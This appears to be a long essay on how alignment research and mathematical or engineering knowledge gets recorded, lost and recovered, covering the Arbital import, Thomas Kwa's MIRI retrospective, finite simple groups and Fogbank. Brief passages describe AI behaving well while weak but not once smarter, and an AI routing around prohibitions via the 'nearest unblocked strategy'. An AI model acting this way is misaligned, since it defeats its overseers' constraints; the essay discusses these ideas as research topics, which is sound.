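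The authors had never given these articles a reading order. The LessWrong team chose about twenty that seemed most engaging and valuable, added a second group of harder ones, and arranged them according to its own taste and the opinions of paid test readers. Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI endorsed the choice. The team also put Arbital's learning paths and lists of prerequisites on the new site, but they are read-only, and people cannot build new ones. Yudkowsky had wanted software that would find each reader a different route through the subject. Most new readers will now presumably follow the team's single route.

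People can edit the pages again, but changes to the best ones, especially those in one author's voice, have to meet a higher standard. Anyone who thinks they can explain a subject better can write a new lens, which leaves the old text unchanged and can overtake it if readers like it more. One of LessWrong's developers hoped this would avoid the fights that break out on Wikipedia when someone rewrites a page. Before the import, a former Wikipedia editor warned that wikis with several versions of each page usually end up abandoned, because there are too few editors to maintain them all.

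Editors can also change an idea slightly when they introduce it. One of Yudkowsky's articles describes a "context disaster", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and in training but not once it is much smarter and in use. In their note, the editors say that people would now call this misgeneralization. Richard Ngo's objection to the term "goal misgeneralization" applies here too. The note helps newcomers connect the article to current research, but readers who stop there may assume that a correct way to generalize existed, an assumption Yudkowsky did not need.

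### What the imported pages hold

The import saved polished explanations, most of them written by very few people. Some record hard-won judgements. The article on the "nearest unblocked strategy" explains why a powerful AI that is forbidden one harmful action will tend to find the next best way to reach its goal that nobody thought to forbid. Another explains why the best outcome according to almost any goal we could write down is likely to be a strange extreme. Newcomers who read these could avoid months of work on fixes that experienced researchers already distrust. A third article explains that you cannot predict exactly what something smarter than you will do, an idea that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had built into the tiling agents problem.

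A reader of the wiki learns that a kind of fix fails, but usually not who tried it, how far they got or why they stopped. Arbital has little on which repairs to the tiling theorems people attempted between 2013 and 2017. The old forum's posts and comments are a better source for that, along with the retrospectives that researchers sometimes publish there. Arbital's red links help a little, since they mark ideas that an author thought needed a page but nobody had explained.

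There is little evidence of how people have used the imported pages. The selection of articles was popular when it appeared, with 208 points on LessWrong, and an editor who featured it said the articles had sharpened ideas he already knew and given him some new ones. A few users said they might start editing. Four later posts and comments linked to the announcement, the last in July 2025, but that count excludes links to the pages themselves. Nobody appears to have published figures for how often people read, edit or cite the pages. Anyone could start counting the edits, because LessWrong keeps a history for each page that includes changes to its lenses and summaries.

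One early reader wanted to dispute a claim in an article about instrumental goals. Pressing the comment button hid the article and invited the reader to propose changes to the page. A developer agreed that this should change, but thought a wiki should make comments less prominent, since many would go out of date. That makes sense for people learning a subject, but a researcher asking why a group abandoned an idea may need those outdated comments.

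## Retrospectives and records of dead ends

Forums and wikis preserve much of what theorists said while they were working, but they seldom record why the work stopped. Retrospectives, written after a project by someone who took part, sometimes do. Alexei Andreev's history of Arbital is one example, and alignment researchers have written several about their research. Most of these give a good description of what the work was like, but few would help a stranger decide whether to try the same idea again.

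### What a later researcher needs

To make that decision about a dead end, a stranger needs to know four things:

- the hope, meaning what the approach would have achieved and why anyone expected it to work
- what the researchers tried, in enough detail to tell their version of the idea from similar ones
- the observation that ended it, such as a counterexample, a proof that would not go through or a deadline
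- what would reopen it, such as a new theorem, cheaper computing or simply more time

People often leave out the last item, because someone who has just given up on an idea has little reason to think about who should take it up again. The history of neural networks shows how much it can matter. A graduate student in Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT from 1997 to 2002 recalls that its members more or less dismissed neural networks. They were friendly with Yann LeCun, who gave talks there and showed them impressive results, but whenever they tried to reproduce his work, their networks failed to train. LeCun had a "training taste" that they did not know how to imitate, so they settled on methods that had better theory and were easier to train. About ten years later, faster chips and the work of Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues made it clear how wrong they had been.

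The observation that ended their interest reflected their own skill and hardware, and was little evidence about the method. If they had written down "LeCun's networks train and ours don't", a later student would have known what to check. The account is a recollection from nearly 30 years later, and its author admits to still being confused about parts of it.

### A year of research with Nate Soares

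*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is an unusually full account of a conceptual alignment project that fell short. In this edited conversation, two facilitators question Kwa about his year at MIRI, and several teammates then add their own views. Kwa, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett began in September 2022. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined around January 2023, and Jeremy Gillen, who later helped form Resolution's agent foundations team, joined in May. Soares mentored them loosely, for about four hours a day, one week in every six.

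The group started by trying to work out when a "sharp left turn" would happen. This is Soares's idea that an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. They later moved on to idealised models of how a mind pursues goals. Kwa found the result underwhelming, though he learned to think more concretely about cognition. Gillen said he learned more in those months than in any other part of his life, but that the project failed by the standard of solving any part of alignment.

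The participants disagreed about the original hope behind the project. Barnett remembered that they first asked how various alignment proposals would break. Soares later seemed to think that the aim had always been to understand cognition, and Barnett thought they would have chosen better problems early on if they had known this. After skimming the conversation, Soares replied that he might be misremembering, but that the hopes driving the project were not really his. He said Hebbar had asked him to mentor the group, and he had reluctantly agreed to provide money and a little attention.

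The record of what the team tried is patchy. Kwa says that for most of the year they would examine a problem, find it intractable or not what they wanted, and drop it after anything from a few days to a few months, but he names only a few of these problems. He spent some months on and off on two side projects, one about how neural networks imitate a style and one about puzzles that require working out what a pronoun refers to, and then found that Soares was not excited about either. The team also looked at symbolic AI, the older approach built on explicit logical rules, and wrote their own version of a standard program for solving logic problems. Kwa had the impression that most efforts at symbolic AI had failed, but at the end of the year he still did not know why. Symbolic AI was a far larger field than alignment theory, yet a motivated newcomer could not easily find out what had ended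 it.

Gillen gives the best account of a single line of work, in which each repair exposed another problem. He wanted the simplest possible agent that could improve its beliefs about the world without changing what its goal meant. He began with an agent that represented the world as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and how they depend on one another. One can sometimes replace part of a Bayes net with something more detailed without changing the variable that the goal refers to. Barnett then pointed out that this agent could not plan to gather evidence. They changed the model until it seemed able to, but then the agent had to model its own future planning.

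They had unintentionally rediscovered the reasons for MIRI's older work on trusting a smarter successor and on logical induction. Gillen says the exercise produced no insights that were new to other people, but he came to understand that work much better and respect it more. His few paragraphs describe what they hoped to do, what they tried and what stopped them, so a reader with some mathematics could work through the same steps on paper. His account also suggests that he had not fully understood from the papers why anyone needed those theories, even though he was working at the organisation that produced them.

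Most of the abandoned proposals have no such record. Kwa says two recurring difficulties "killed a bunch of proposals". One was reflection, in which an agent reasons about its own reasoning, and the other was making sure that a system's concepts keep the meaning its designers intended. He was not closely involved in that part and doesn't name the proposals. Kwa had mentioned a dozen ways reflection could go wrong, and in the comments under *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience*, a reader asked for a complete list. Kwa didn't have one. The team had tried to make one early on, then shifted to building concrete models. The reader accepted that this may have been the right choice but thought even a draft list would help other people.

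Kwa suggests that experiments might reopen the subject by showing what form reflection takes in real systems. Theorists could then assume that form and might get further than his team, which had to consider every possibility.

### What the secrecy rules cost

The project had what Kwa called an info bubble. The team could share its own ideas at its discretion, but needed Soares's approval to share ideas that came from him. Since the team was trying to absorb his way of thinking, it was hard to tell which ideas were his. Before sharing anything, they would have had to trace where each insight came from, and Kwa says this discouraged them from sharing at all.

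Soares later described the agreement differently. He said that the team owed its privacy obligations to Hebbar and Hebbar's judgement, not to him, and that he had tried to tell everyone so. Some of the team therefore spent a year following a rule they attributed to Soares that was stricter than the one he thought he had set.

Kwa also reconstructed the reasoning behind the caution, with numbers he called very rough. The worry was that Soares's way of thinking would spread to AI companies and speed them up. The chance of that is

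$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{useful}) \times P(\text{spreads} \mid \text{useful}).$$

Kwa estimated that useful ideas had a 15% chance of spreading from a careful team and a 50% chance from one that talked to many people without publishing. Earlier, when he was more confident in some of the methods, he would have put the chance that the ideas were useful at 45%, which makes the risk of useful ideas spreading about 7% to 22%. After a year without impressive results, he lowered that estimate of usefulness to 15%, and the risk fell to about 2% to 7.5%.

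By this reasoning, a project's failure is a reason to worry less about describing it, and Kwa said this made him less concerned about sharing most things. MIRI could apply the same argument to the programme that Soares had kept private by default, which he reported in 2020 had largely failed. The argument is weaker if the team failed because it was inexperienced, since a more skilled group might still do something dangerous with the ideas. Except for Barnett, who had a master's degree in physics, no one on Kwa's team had more than about a year and a half of research experience.

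Secrecy also delayed criticism. Near the end, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher outside MIRI, who told them their ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for many easy discoveries to remain. Kwa said he would have left earlier if he had heard this sooner. Gillen, though, thought the secrecy requirements were basically reasonable, and Hebbar was still excited at the end about a direction he had begun in June. Outside criticism at the start might have prevented that work or improved it.

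### What readers took from the dialogue

One reader had wondered what became of the project and found the account helpful, though it would have helped more if they had not already known some of the people. Another, who had studied neuroscience, disputed a lesson Kwa had drawn. Kwa had suggested that biochemistry advanced through data after theory had failed, and that relativity would have been easy to discover with enough measurements. The reader replied that Erwin Schrödinger had worked out from theory in 1944 that the hereditary material must be an aperiodic crystal, and that this guided the search for DNA's structure. The lesson would have gone uncorrected in a private memo, but Kwa added notes to the dialogue saying that the comment had changed his mind about relativity and gave important context on DNA.

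Many other readers wrote about Soares's manner instead. Kwa had written that Soares was visibly distressed when people misunderstood him, and that this made the team reluctant to disagree. Former colleagues and others added their own experiences. Kwa was sad that this discussion crowded out the questions about secrecy and research method, and the moderators moved much of it to *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience*. Someone considering a frank retrospective might notice that the most personal part of this one got the most attention.

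### Records of other projects

The alignment company Conjecture published a retrospective on its first eight months while it was still growing (Conjecture, 2022). It had started with three founders and five employees, and in that time it had explored several research agendas, run a programme called Refine, published a policy on dangerous information and raised investment. Commenters on the Alignment Forum version (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022) liked its candour. One of them, Ben Pace, praised the company for separating "we shipped things we like" from "we made progress on alignment".

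That separation is useful, because a list of outputs can make a line of research look healthy after the researchers have lost faith in it. But eight months is early to judge any approach, and a company that needs investors has reasons to present its setbacks as lessons. Conjecture later moved away from its main research on the inner workings of language models, a change the 2022 account came too soon to explain.

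An earlier case at MIRI shows how easily people can mistake an abandoned problem for a failed one. MIRI (2016) announced that half its team, three people, would spend most of their time on aligning advanced machine learning systems (AAMLS), an agenda of eight theoretical problems. *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* is a statement by one of the researchers, who stresses that it is personal and speaks for nobody else. Another observer had the impression that MIRI never did much of this work because the key researchers left, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI confirmed this. If so, the eight problems were mostly untested, but someone who knew only that MIRI had dropped them might have ruled them out.

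The tidiest records come from outside conceptual research. In *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, Boris the Brave (2025) described three experiments from a sabbatical spent learning about AI safety.

| Hope | What he tried | Why he stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Language models multiply the way they add, after taking logarithms, since $\log ab = \log a + \log b$ | Looked inside a model for a representation of each number's logarithm | He found one, but removing it had no significant effect on the model |
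| A small model could explain why it is so hard to see how language models store facts | Trained small models to memorise random true-or-false facts | What they learned depended on coincidences in the facts, and the main measurement, about 2 bits per parameter, was already a standard result |
| A new and cheaper way to pick out features inside a model would find good ones | Adapted the code and cut one kind of error by 10% | He was not convinced that the features were good enough, and he had other work |

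Each entry takes a few paragraphs and links to a longer note and to the code, though one reader found that the last project's code was private. He did not say outright what it would take to reopen any of the projects, though the last may need little more than spare time. The list is easier to write than a theorist's would be, because an experiment usually ends with a number. A theorist often drops a definition because it no longer seems to capture the right idea, and has to explain that idea before the reason makes sense. Hebbar made a similar point about his own work. One person can have a good enough sense of an informal problem to work on it and still be unable to convey it to anyone else.

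Richard Ngo's 2026 retrospective covers the whole field in five posts. He argues that alignment research gave up its early scientific ambitions for engineering and helped speed up AI development. He names people freely and did not show most of them the text beforehand, though he invited corrections. He points out that he now works on agent foundations, so he has an interest in concluding that it deserved more support. The recollection from Poggio's laboratory was published because its author objected to a claim in Ngo's draft about the history of learning theory, and Ngo included the objection in full.

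Even with many participants still around, people discussing Ngo's account could not easily establish what MIRI had hoped for in 2016. Wei Dai, who did early work on decision theory, said that MIRI had planned to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team. Ngo asked for evidence that this was still the plan in 2016. Dai cited MIRI's statement of the plan around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction that he could find until much later, and something Jessica Taylor, who worked there at the time, had told him. MIRI had published many papers in those years, but Dai knew of no document that recorded when it gave up the plan.

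### How a verdict travels

A researcher whom MIRI used to pay, who now has a separate mathematical programme, complains that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that any approach of that kind was doomed. MIRI's pessimism also weakened motivation, because if MIRI was right there was no hope anyway, so people might as well assume it was wrong and work on something else.

MIRI's leaders had not said that agent foundations could not work. Soares's 2020 statement was about the secret programme and left open why it had failed, and the 2024 objection to the Agent Foundations team's work was that it would not produce useful results soon enough. People who heard that MIRI had given up could not tell whether it had made these judgements or proved the work impossible. The former MIRI researcher thought MIRI had engaged too little with learning theory, complexity theory and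 control theory, partly out of hubris. If that is right, people who know those subjects should try again, though many concluded the opposite.

Funders' verdicts can spread in the same way. According to Ngo, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy gave MIRI \$3.75 million in 2017 and OpenAI \$30 million. Its officer Daniel Dewey wrote that a main reason for not giving MIRI more was that agent foundations "has not gained much support among AI researchers". Ngo objects that most of those researchers did not yet take advanced AI seriously. Their lack of interest supported Dewey's concern that the work was unlikely to attract them, but it did not reveal a mistake in the theory. Because Dewey wrote his reason down, Ngo could dispute it nine years later.

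### How much MIRI's slow progress proves

MIRI's record did not discourage John Wentworth. In *The Plan*, he gave his own research into agency a better than even chance of working in time. He and Scott Garrabrant disagreed about how much to discount MIRI's years of slow progress, which Garrabrant thought should count for at least half.

Wentworth defended a steeper discount by going through MIRI's main work piece by piece. He argued that Yudkowsky's early essays were mostly about how people can think better, and that logical induction might apply to a bacterium but was mainly interesting for problems of self-reference. In his view, *Embedded Agency* came closest to a general theory, but even that started from MIRI's existing problems rather than a survey of all kinds of agent. He would also have approached tiling differently, using agents that copy themselves as the starting point for a model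 of evolution, then adding mutations and comparing the results with biology. He had found progress fairly quick when he aimed directly at a general theory.

A simple model shows what they disagree about. Suppose that a problem is either tractable, so that researchers solve it at an average rate of $r$ per researcher-year, or so hard that they practically never will. If $N$ researcher-years pass without a solution, and a fraction $w$ of that effort bore on the problem, the odds that it is hard go up by a factor of

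$$e^{rwN}.$$

Garrabrant counted about four public-facing researchers over a decade, so $N$ is about 40. I assume $r = 1/20$, an invented figure, and start from even odds.

| Share of MIRI's work that bore on the question ($w$) | Factor in favour of "hard" | Remaining chance that it is tractable |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 7.4 | 12% |
| Half (Garrabrant's minimum) | 2.7 | 27% |
| A tenth | 1.2 | 45% |

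People who agree about everything else can reach very different conclusions depending on $w$, and outsiders cannot determine its value from the papers. That value depends on what the researchers were trying to do from month to month and what they dropped before writing anything. Even Garrabrant could speak from memory only about the period from 2017 onward. The model also treats the four as separate attempts, although colleagues who share assumptions tend to fail for the same reason.

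$N$ is uncertain too. Garrabrant counted only researchers who were public enough for outsiders to learn from their lack of progress, which leaves out the secret programme. An outsider who knew what that programme had tried might think Wentworth's problem is harder, or might find that the secret work was about something else. "No solution" is also partly a matter of opinion, since someone who regards logical induction as a major part of the theory would not say those years produced nothing. Wentworth and Garrabrant could narrow their disagreement because one had been at MIRI and the other knew its work well, but most people who hear that MIRI made slow progress have to guess.

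In *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth expected the field to go from not knowing which questions to ask to having a workable set of tools within about five years. That time is almost up. Forecasts like this are a good check on any retrospective he writes later.

### Why so few exist

Participants most readily admit that their memories are unreliable, and having more than one witness helps with this. Kwa's dialogue would have been misleading about the secrecy agreement if Soares had not replied. Loyalty is harder to correct for. The researcher who criticised MIRI's neglect of neighbouring fields had mostly not felt comfortable saying so while employed there, although MIRI had never applied any pressure. People also remember less by the time they feel free to speak.

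Research on experiments suggests that most of the loss happens before anyone submits a paper. In *Publication bias in the social sciences*, Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits (2014) followed 221 survey experiments that had all passed the same review before they ran. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies that found nothing, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Researchers often did not bother to write up their studies, and this was a bigger obstacle to publication than the journals were. Franco and her colleagues could measure this only because a single programme had run all the experiments and kept a list, and nobody keeps such a list of the definitions that theorists have tried.

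Kwa had meant to write about the project ever since it ended but had not managed to. Two facilitators each spent several hours drawing the account out of him, and he thought it might never have existed without them. That is little time compared with a year of several people's work. Other groups could easily do the same by holding an interview soon after a project ends and inviting teammates and the mentor to add their own versions.

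Authors who publish their failures still choose which ones to show. Boris the Brave included only projects that "still have something to say". A commenter said that most failed projects never reach a write-up with code, and wanted to hear about ones that had failed earlier, with the embarrassing mistakes left in. Others objected to the word "failed", so he named the next instalment *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)* (2025).

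AISafety.com keeps a "graveyard" of discontinued projects on its map of the field. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen* proposes a database of open questions and the current progress on each, maintained mostly by AI. Software could collect most of that from published work. But only former members could explain why a project ended and what would make it worth restarting, so somebody would have to ask them.

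## Lost and recovered knowledge in mathematics and engineering

Sometimes the people who understand a subject retire or die before anyone asks them about it, and anyone who wants the knowledge back has to work from what they left behind. Mathematicians and engineers have both had to do this. One recovery cost a government agency an extra \$69 million, and another has occupied a handful of mathematicians for more than forty years.

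### Invariant theory

Invariant theory was one of the busiest parts of algebra in the second half of the nineteenth century. It deals with quantities that stay the same when someone changes the variables in a formula. Take the expression $ax^2 + bxy + cy^2$, replace $x$ by $\alpha x + \beta y$ and $y$ by $\gamma x + \delta y$, and multiply everything out. This gives an expression of the same shape with new coefficients $a'$, $b'$ and $c'$, and

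$$b'^2 - 4a'c' = (\alpha\delta - \beta\gamma)^2\,(b^2 - 4ac).$$

A linear change of variables in $ax^2 + bxy + cy^2$ changes the quantity $b^2 - 4ac$ only by a factor that depends on the substitution. Arthur Cayley and James Joseph Sylvester in Britain and Paul Gordan in Germany looked for all such invariants of more complicated expressions, and filled pages with lists calculated by hand. In 1868 Gordan proved that for any expression in two variables, every invariant can be built from a finite list of them.

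David Hilbert proved the same for any number of variables in 1890, by a very different route. He first showed that any collection of polynomials contains a finite number, $I_1, \dots, I_n$, from which one can write every other member as

$$I = A_1 I_1 + \dots + A_n I_n,$$

where the $A_j$ are also polynomials. If $I$ and the $I_j$ are invariants, the $A_j$ need not be, but Hilbert used a procedure similar to averaging to replace each $A_j$ by an invariant while keeping the equation true. The new $A_j$ have lower degree than $I$, so one can repeat the step on them until only the $I_j$ and ordinary numbers remain. The argument proves that a finite list exists without producing one.

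*The Death of a Mathematical Theory* (1966), by the sociologist Charles Fisher, attributes the decline of invariant theory to its practitioners' failure to place successors, although mathematicians have often said that Hilbert ended the subject by answering its main question. The careers of the leading figures fit Fisher's explanation. Gordan supervised hardly any doctoral students. The best known of them, Emmy Noether, calculated more than 300 forms for her 1907 dissertation, later dismissed it as rubbish, and made her name in abstract algebra. Sylvester taught a group of young Americans at Johns Hopkins University, but he returned to England in 1883, and few of them went on to train researchers.

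Invariant theory also still had open problems. Hilbert's theorem did not supply the lists of basic invariants that Gordan's generation had been compiling. Andries Brouwer and Mihaela Popoviciu completed the lists for two-variable expressions of degree 9 and 10 only in 2010, using computers to find 92 basic invariants for degree 9 and 106 for degree 10. Hilbert included a question about invariants in his 1900 list of 23 problems, and Masayoshi Nagata answered it only in 1959.

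Still, Hilbert had told a friend in 1892 that he was leaving the field, and a student choosing a topic a few years later had little reason to enter it. I think the two explanations overlap more than they seem to. William Thurston's theorems on foliations also left many questions open, but people stayed away because they thought he was finishing the subject. A famous result can end a field by discouraging students from entering it, even if it leaves questions open.

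The papers on invariant theory stayed in libraries, and people returned to them when they had a new use for them. Hermann Weyl rebuilt much of the theory in the language of group representations in *The Classical Groups* (1939). David Mumford wanted to construct spaces whose points stand for geometric shapes, and he based *Geometric Invariant Theory* (1965) partly on a tool he found in a paper Hilbert had published in 1893. But mathematicians had lost fluency in the symbolic shorthand that Gordan's contemporaries used for calculation. Later readers found it baffling, and in 1984 Joseph Kung and Gian-Carlo Rota had to work out a rigorous account of why it gave correct answers.

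This loss is hard to measure. Some of the results went unread for 70 years, but in the meantime algebraists developed the methods that Weyl and Mumford brought to invariant theory. The subject might have revived more slowly if those algebraists had all stayed to compile lists of invariants.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of operations that one can carry out one after another and undo, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Mathematicians can break any finite group down into simple groups, which do not break down further, much as they can factor a whole number into primes. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups:

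- the cyclic groups of prime order, such as the rotations of a regular polygon with a prime number of sides
- the alternating groups, which are the even rearrangements of five or more objects
- the groups of Lie type, families that mathematicians mostly build from matrices
- 26 exceptions known as sporadic groups, the smallest with 7,920 elements and the largest with about $8 \times 10^{53}$

To prove the list complete, group theorists assumed that a simple group was missing and studied the smallest such group. Every simple group inside it had to be on the list, so they could infer a lot about its structure. They sorted the possibilities into cases and showed in each case that the group was one they already knew. Different people wrote up different cases, so a mistake by any of them might have left an undiscovered group off the list.

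Daniel Gorenstein did more than anyone to coordinate the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, a lecture at the 1978 International Congress of Mathematicians, he predicted that the proof would cover at least 5,000 journal pages, of which perhaps 80% existed in print or preprint (Gorenstein, 1978). Group theorists declared it complete in 1981. In *A Group Theory of Group Theory*, the historian Alma Steingart (2012) estimated its length at 5,000 to 10,000 pages in 300 to 500 articles, and others have since counted about 15,000 pages.

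Steingart argues that the techniques used to classify the finite simple groups spread mainly through teaching and personal contact, and that the printed proofs were a kind of shorthand for arguments that group theorists had already settled among themselves. From the 1980s, she thinks, the proof was in danger of "uninvention". The papers would survive, but nobody outside a shrinking community would know which ones to read or how they fitted together. Some of the articles also cited others that were never published, according to Solomon's *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, a 2018 progress report by one of the participants.

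Few young mathematicians were learning the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, partly because the theorem had already helped solve so many of the field's problems. Michael Aschbacher, who had proved large parts of it, wrote in 2004 that virtually none of the major problems in finite group theory from before 1980 were still open (excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*). In 2015 Scientific American described Inna Capdeboscq of the University of Warwick, then 44, as one of the few younger researchers to have studied the theorem in depth.

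### Mason's manuscript

One case in the proof covers the quasithin groups, which are the simple groups $G$ with $e(G) \le 2$. John Thompson had introduced $e(G)$ as a measure of size. Roughly, it is the largest number of independent, commuting elements of a single odd prime order in any of the subgroups that come from elements of $G$ of order 2, 4, 8 and so on. Quasithin groups are hard to handle because being small in this sense leaves less structure to reason about.

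Geoffrey Mason announced in about 1980 that he had classified the quasithin groups, but he never published the work. Although a few people had copies of his long manuscript, he had sent it out slowly, a section at a time, and years passed before anyone realised it was incomplete. Aschbacher finished the classification from where the manuscript stopped, assuming that Mason had proved everything he claimed. Aschbacher had read the manuscript only superficially, but even so he noticed what looked like missing steps in Mason's part.

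For years, the theorem rested on an unfinished text that few people, if any, had read closely. Each specialist could reasonably suppose that somebody else had checked it, and there was little credit in finishing part of a theorem that was officially done. Group theorists found other gaps during those two decades and closed most of them quickly. Aschbacher described only this one as presenting serious difficulties.

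In January 1996 Aschbacher and Stephen Smith started a new, more general classification, and they described their approach in *Quasithin Groups* (1998). According to Ronan's *The Classification*, the finished proof runs to about 1,200 pages in two volumes, which came out in November 2004. They found no new groups to add to the list, so in that sense Mason's announcement had been right, but it took two leading experts almost nine years to establish that.

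Aschbacher and Smith wrote a new proof rather than repair Mason's manuscript. They wanted a broader theorem than Mason's, one that could also be used in a second proof of the whole classification, and an expert who has to check every line of someone else's unfinished argument may save little time by keeping it. Mason's work probably helped most by indicating what the answer was. Even that was uncertain, because people who do not expect to find a group may be careless in ruling it out. Ronan quotes a worry that somebody with "no overwhelming conviction" that such a group existed might have "disproved" a real one somewhere in the programme.

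### Writing the proof a second time

By then the second proof was well under way. In 1981 Gorenstein and Richard Lyons had agreed to write a complete proof in a series of books, assuming only a short, explicit list of background results. Ronald Solomon joined them the following spring at their invitation. They also meant to prove the "well-known" facts that the original papers relied on, since some of those proofs had never been published.

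Gorenstein died in August 1992, before the first volume of *The classification of the finite simple groups* by Gorenstein, Lyons and colleagues (1994) was published. Six volumes had appeared by 2005, but the seventh did not follow until 2018. That year, Solomon expected there to be twelve volumes and hoped to complete them by 2023. Ten had appeared by then. Gorenstein is still credited as a co-author of the ninth and tenth, along with Capdeboscq.

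The remaining work in 2018 included a 600-page manuscript by Gernot Stroth, drafts of a companion volume, and the case $e(G) = 3$, which Solomon considered the main obstacle to finishing on time. He mentioned one statement that would help with that case. Mathematicians already know that it is true because it follows from the classification, but to avoid circular reasoning, the authors need a proof that does not rely on the classification.

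Work on the second proof of the classification of finite simple groups began while most of the people who had made the first were alive, which probably made it possible. It has still taken longer than the main work on the first proof, which Solomon, in *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* (1995), dates mostly to between 1950 and 1980. More than 100 mathematicians produced the first proof, and the second has had only a few authors.

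Other people have since found their own reason to learn the material, and as with invariant theory, newcomers seem to arrive when there is something new to prove. The theory of fusion systems, which came from topology and representation theory, has grown into a field with its own open problems. Capdeboscq, Henke and Liebeck (2025), in *Finite Groups, Fusion Systems and Applications*, describe its potential for a new proof of part of the classification of finite simple groups.

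### Checking the original by machine

On 26 October 2026, the AI company Axiom announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Over 24 days, its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step against basic logical axioms. According to *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* in the Hindustan Times, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

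The AI agents that formalized the classification of finite simple groups followed the original proof rather than the second one. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues write in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the proof's main steps, and took another route. According to the Chinese site 虎嗅网, in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the agents found 34 major logical discrepancies, and a key claim in a 1986 paper by John Walter was false because one particular group is a counterexample. Axiom's team repaired the argument with Lyons and Solomon, using a theory Solomon had developed in 1976. The flaw had remained for 40 years in a proof that experts were rewriting line by line, though with a different strategy.

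This is Axiom's own account, but the code is public and others can run it. If it holds up, the project recovered written knowledge faster than specialists expected. Seven months earlier, Testa (2026), in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project*, had told an audience in Beijing that the code AI systems were then writing was verbose and hard to maintain, and could not scale to this theorem.

Testa's other concerns still apply. He warned that AI systems are more prone than people to write a definition that does not quite mean what it should. The kernel cannot detect this because it checks whether the conclusion follows, not whether the definitions are right. Somebody who understands finite groups has to read the final statement and everything it depends on. The rest is too long to read, since at one line a second, without sleep, 43.1 million lines would take about 16 months. Group theorists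 can now be much more confident that the list is complete, but few additional people understand why. Capdeboscq said in 2015 that the list is "just a bunch of symbols" unless we know what every object on it is.

### Judgement that only designers have

Steingart's word "uninvention" also appears in the title of MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They used historical records and designers' recollections to argue that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which designers acquire by working with experienced designers. They concluded that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old, the weapons would in an important but qualified sense have been uninvented, and anyone who developed them again would be partly reinventing them.

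The published physics would remain, however, and so would the knowledge that nuclear weapons work. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that these are not enough, and their best support is how badly the first designers underestimated the task. In The Independent, they recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because its work would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

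The same example can support the opposite conclusion. The wartime designers succeeded within a few years with no predecessors to learn from, so a gap in the tradition need not be permanent. Closing it would mean repeating something close to the original effort, which a government might fund and a small charity could not. MacKenzie and Spinardi were also predicting what would happen if design stopped, since they could not observe it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons programme, alongside its materials, its institutions and what the weapons mean to people.

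### Remaking a material after its makers had left

The American government did observe a smaller loss of knowledge. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, decided to extend the life of one type until at least 2040. The work required Fogbank, a material last made in the 1980s. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, the agency saw at once that this could be a problem and briefly considered a substitute.

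GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the programme and reported in March 2009 that the NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". The agency had kept few records of the process, and nearly all the staff who knew it had retired or left. According to the Herald, the government had also demolished the old plant in the 1990s. The auditors put the cost overrun from the material at \$69 million, and the work also fell behind schedule.

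The NNSA denied that it had lost the knowledge. In its reply, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published, it admitted that retirements had made it harder to recreate the capability from scratch, but said it had solved the problems and that the new material was as good as the original, if not better. The centre, which campaigns for arms reduction, blamed mismanagement. The auditors had written that the agency did not effectively manage one of the programme's highest risks, and the centre argued that this did not show a shortage of expertise.

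I don't think these accounts conflict. The loss of staff and records created the risk, and poor management turned it into a delay. The agency had years of warning and a plan for dealing with the risk. A better-run programme would still have had to relearn the process, but it would have started earlier.

Recovering the process cost little compared with the warhead refurbishment that depended on it. Official estimates for the refurbishment ranged from \$2.1 billion to \$6.2 billion, so the overrun was between 1% and 3% of the total. The process had been unused for about 25 years. Under the model economists use for forgetting in factories, with a loss of 5% a month, about two ten-millionths of the original know-how would remain. That describes the staff's experience fairly well, but the model leaves out the other resources a successor has.

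The agency paid for the recovery but did not get much better at avoiding the need for another. GAO had recommended that the NNSA draw up realistic schedules with room for unexpected technical problems, and later closed the recommendation as not implemented. *Government watchdog finds 3 issues disrupting US nuclear modernization efforts*, a news report reposted by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, describes a later audit that found similar trouble with other materials because staff had documented the recipes poorly or seldom practised the processes.

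### What makes recovery cheap

How hard it was to recover the knowledge in these cases depended mainly on whether people knew the thing could be done, whether artefacts such as papers or samples had survived, whether anyone who had done the work was available, and whether there was a test of success.

| Case | Known to be possible? | Surviving artefacts | Surviving people | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
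| Invariant theory | Yes | Papers and tables | Almost nobody fluent in the old methods | Proof or calculation |
| Quasithin groups | Widely believed | An incomplete manuscript | A few experts | Proof |
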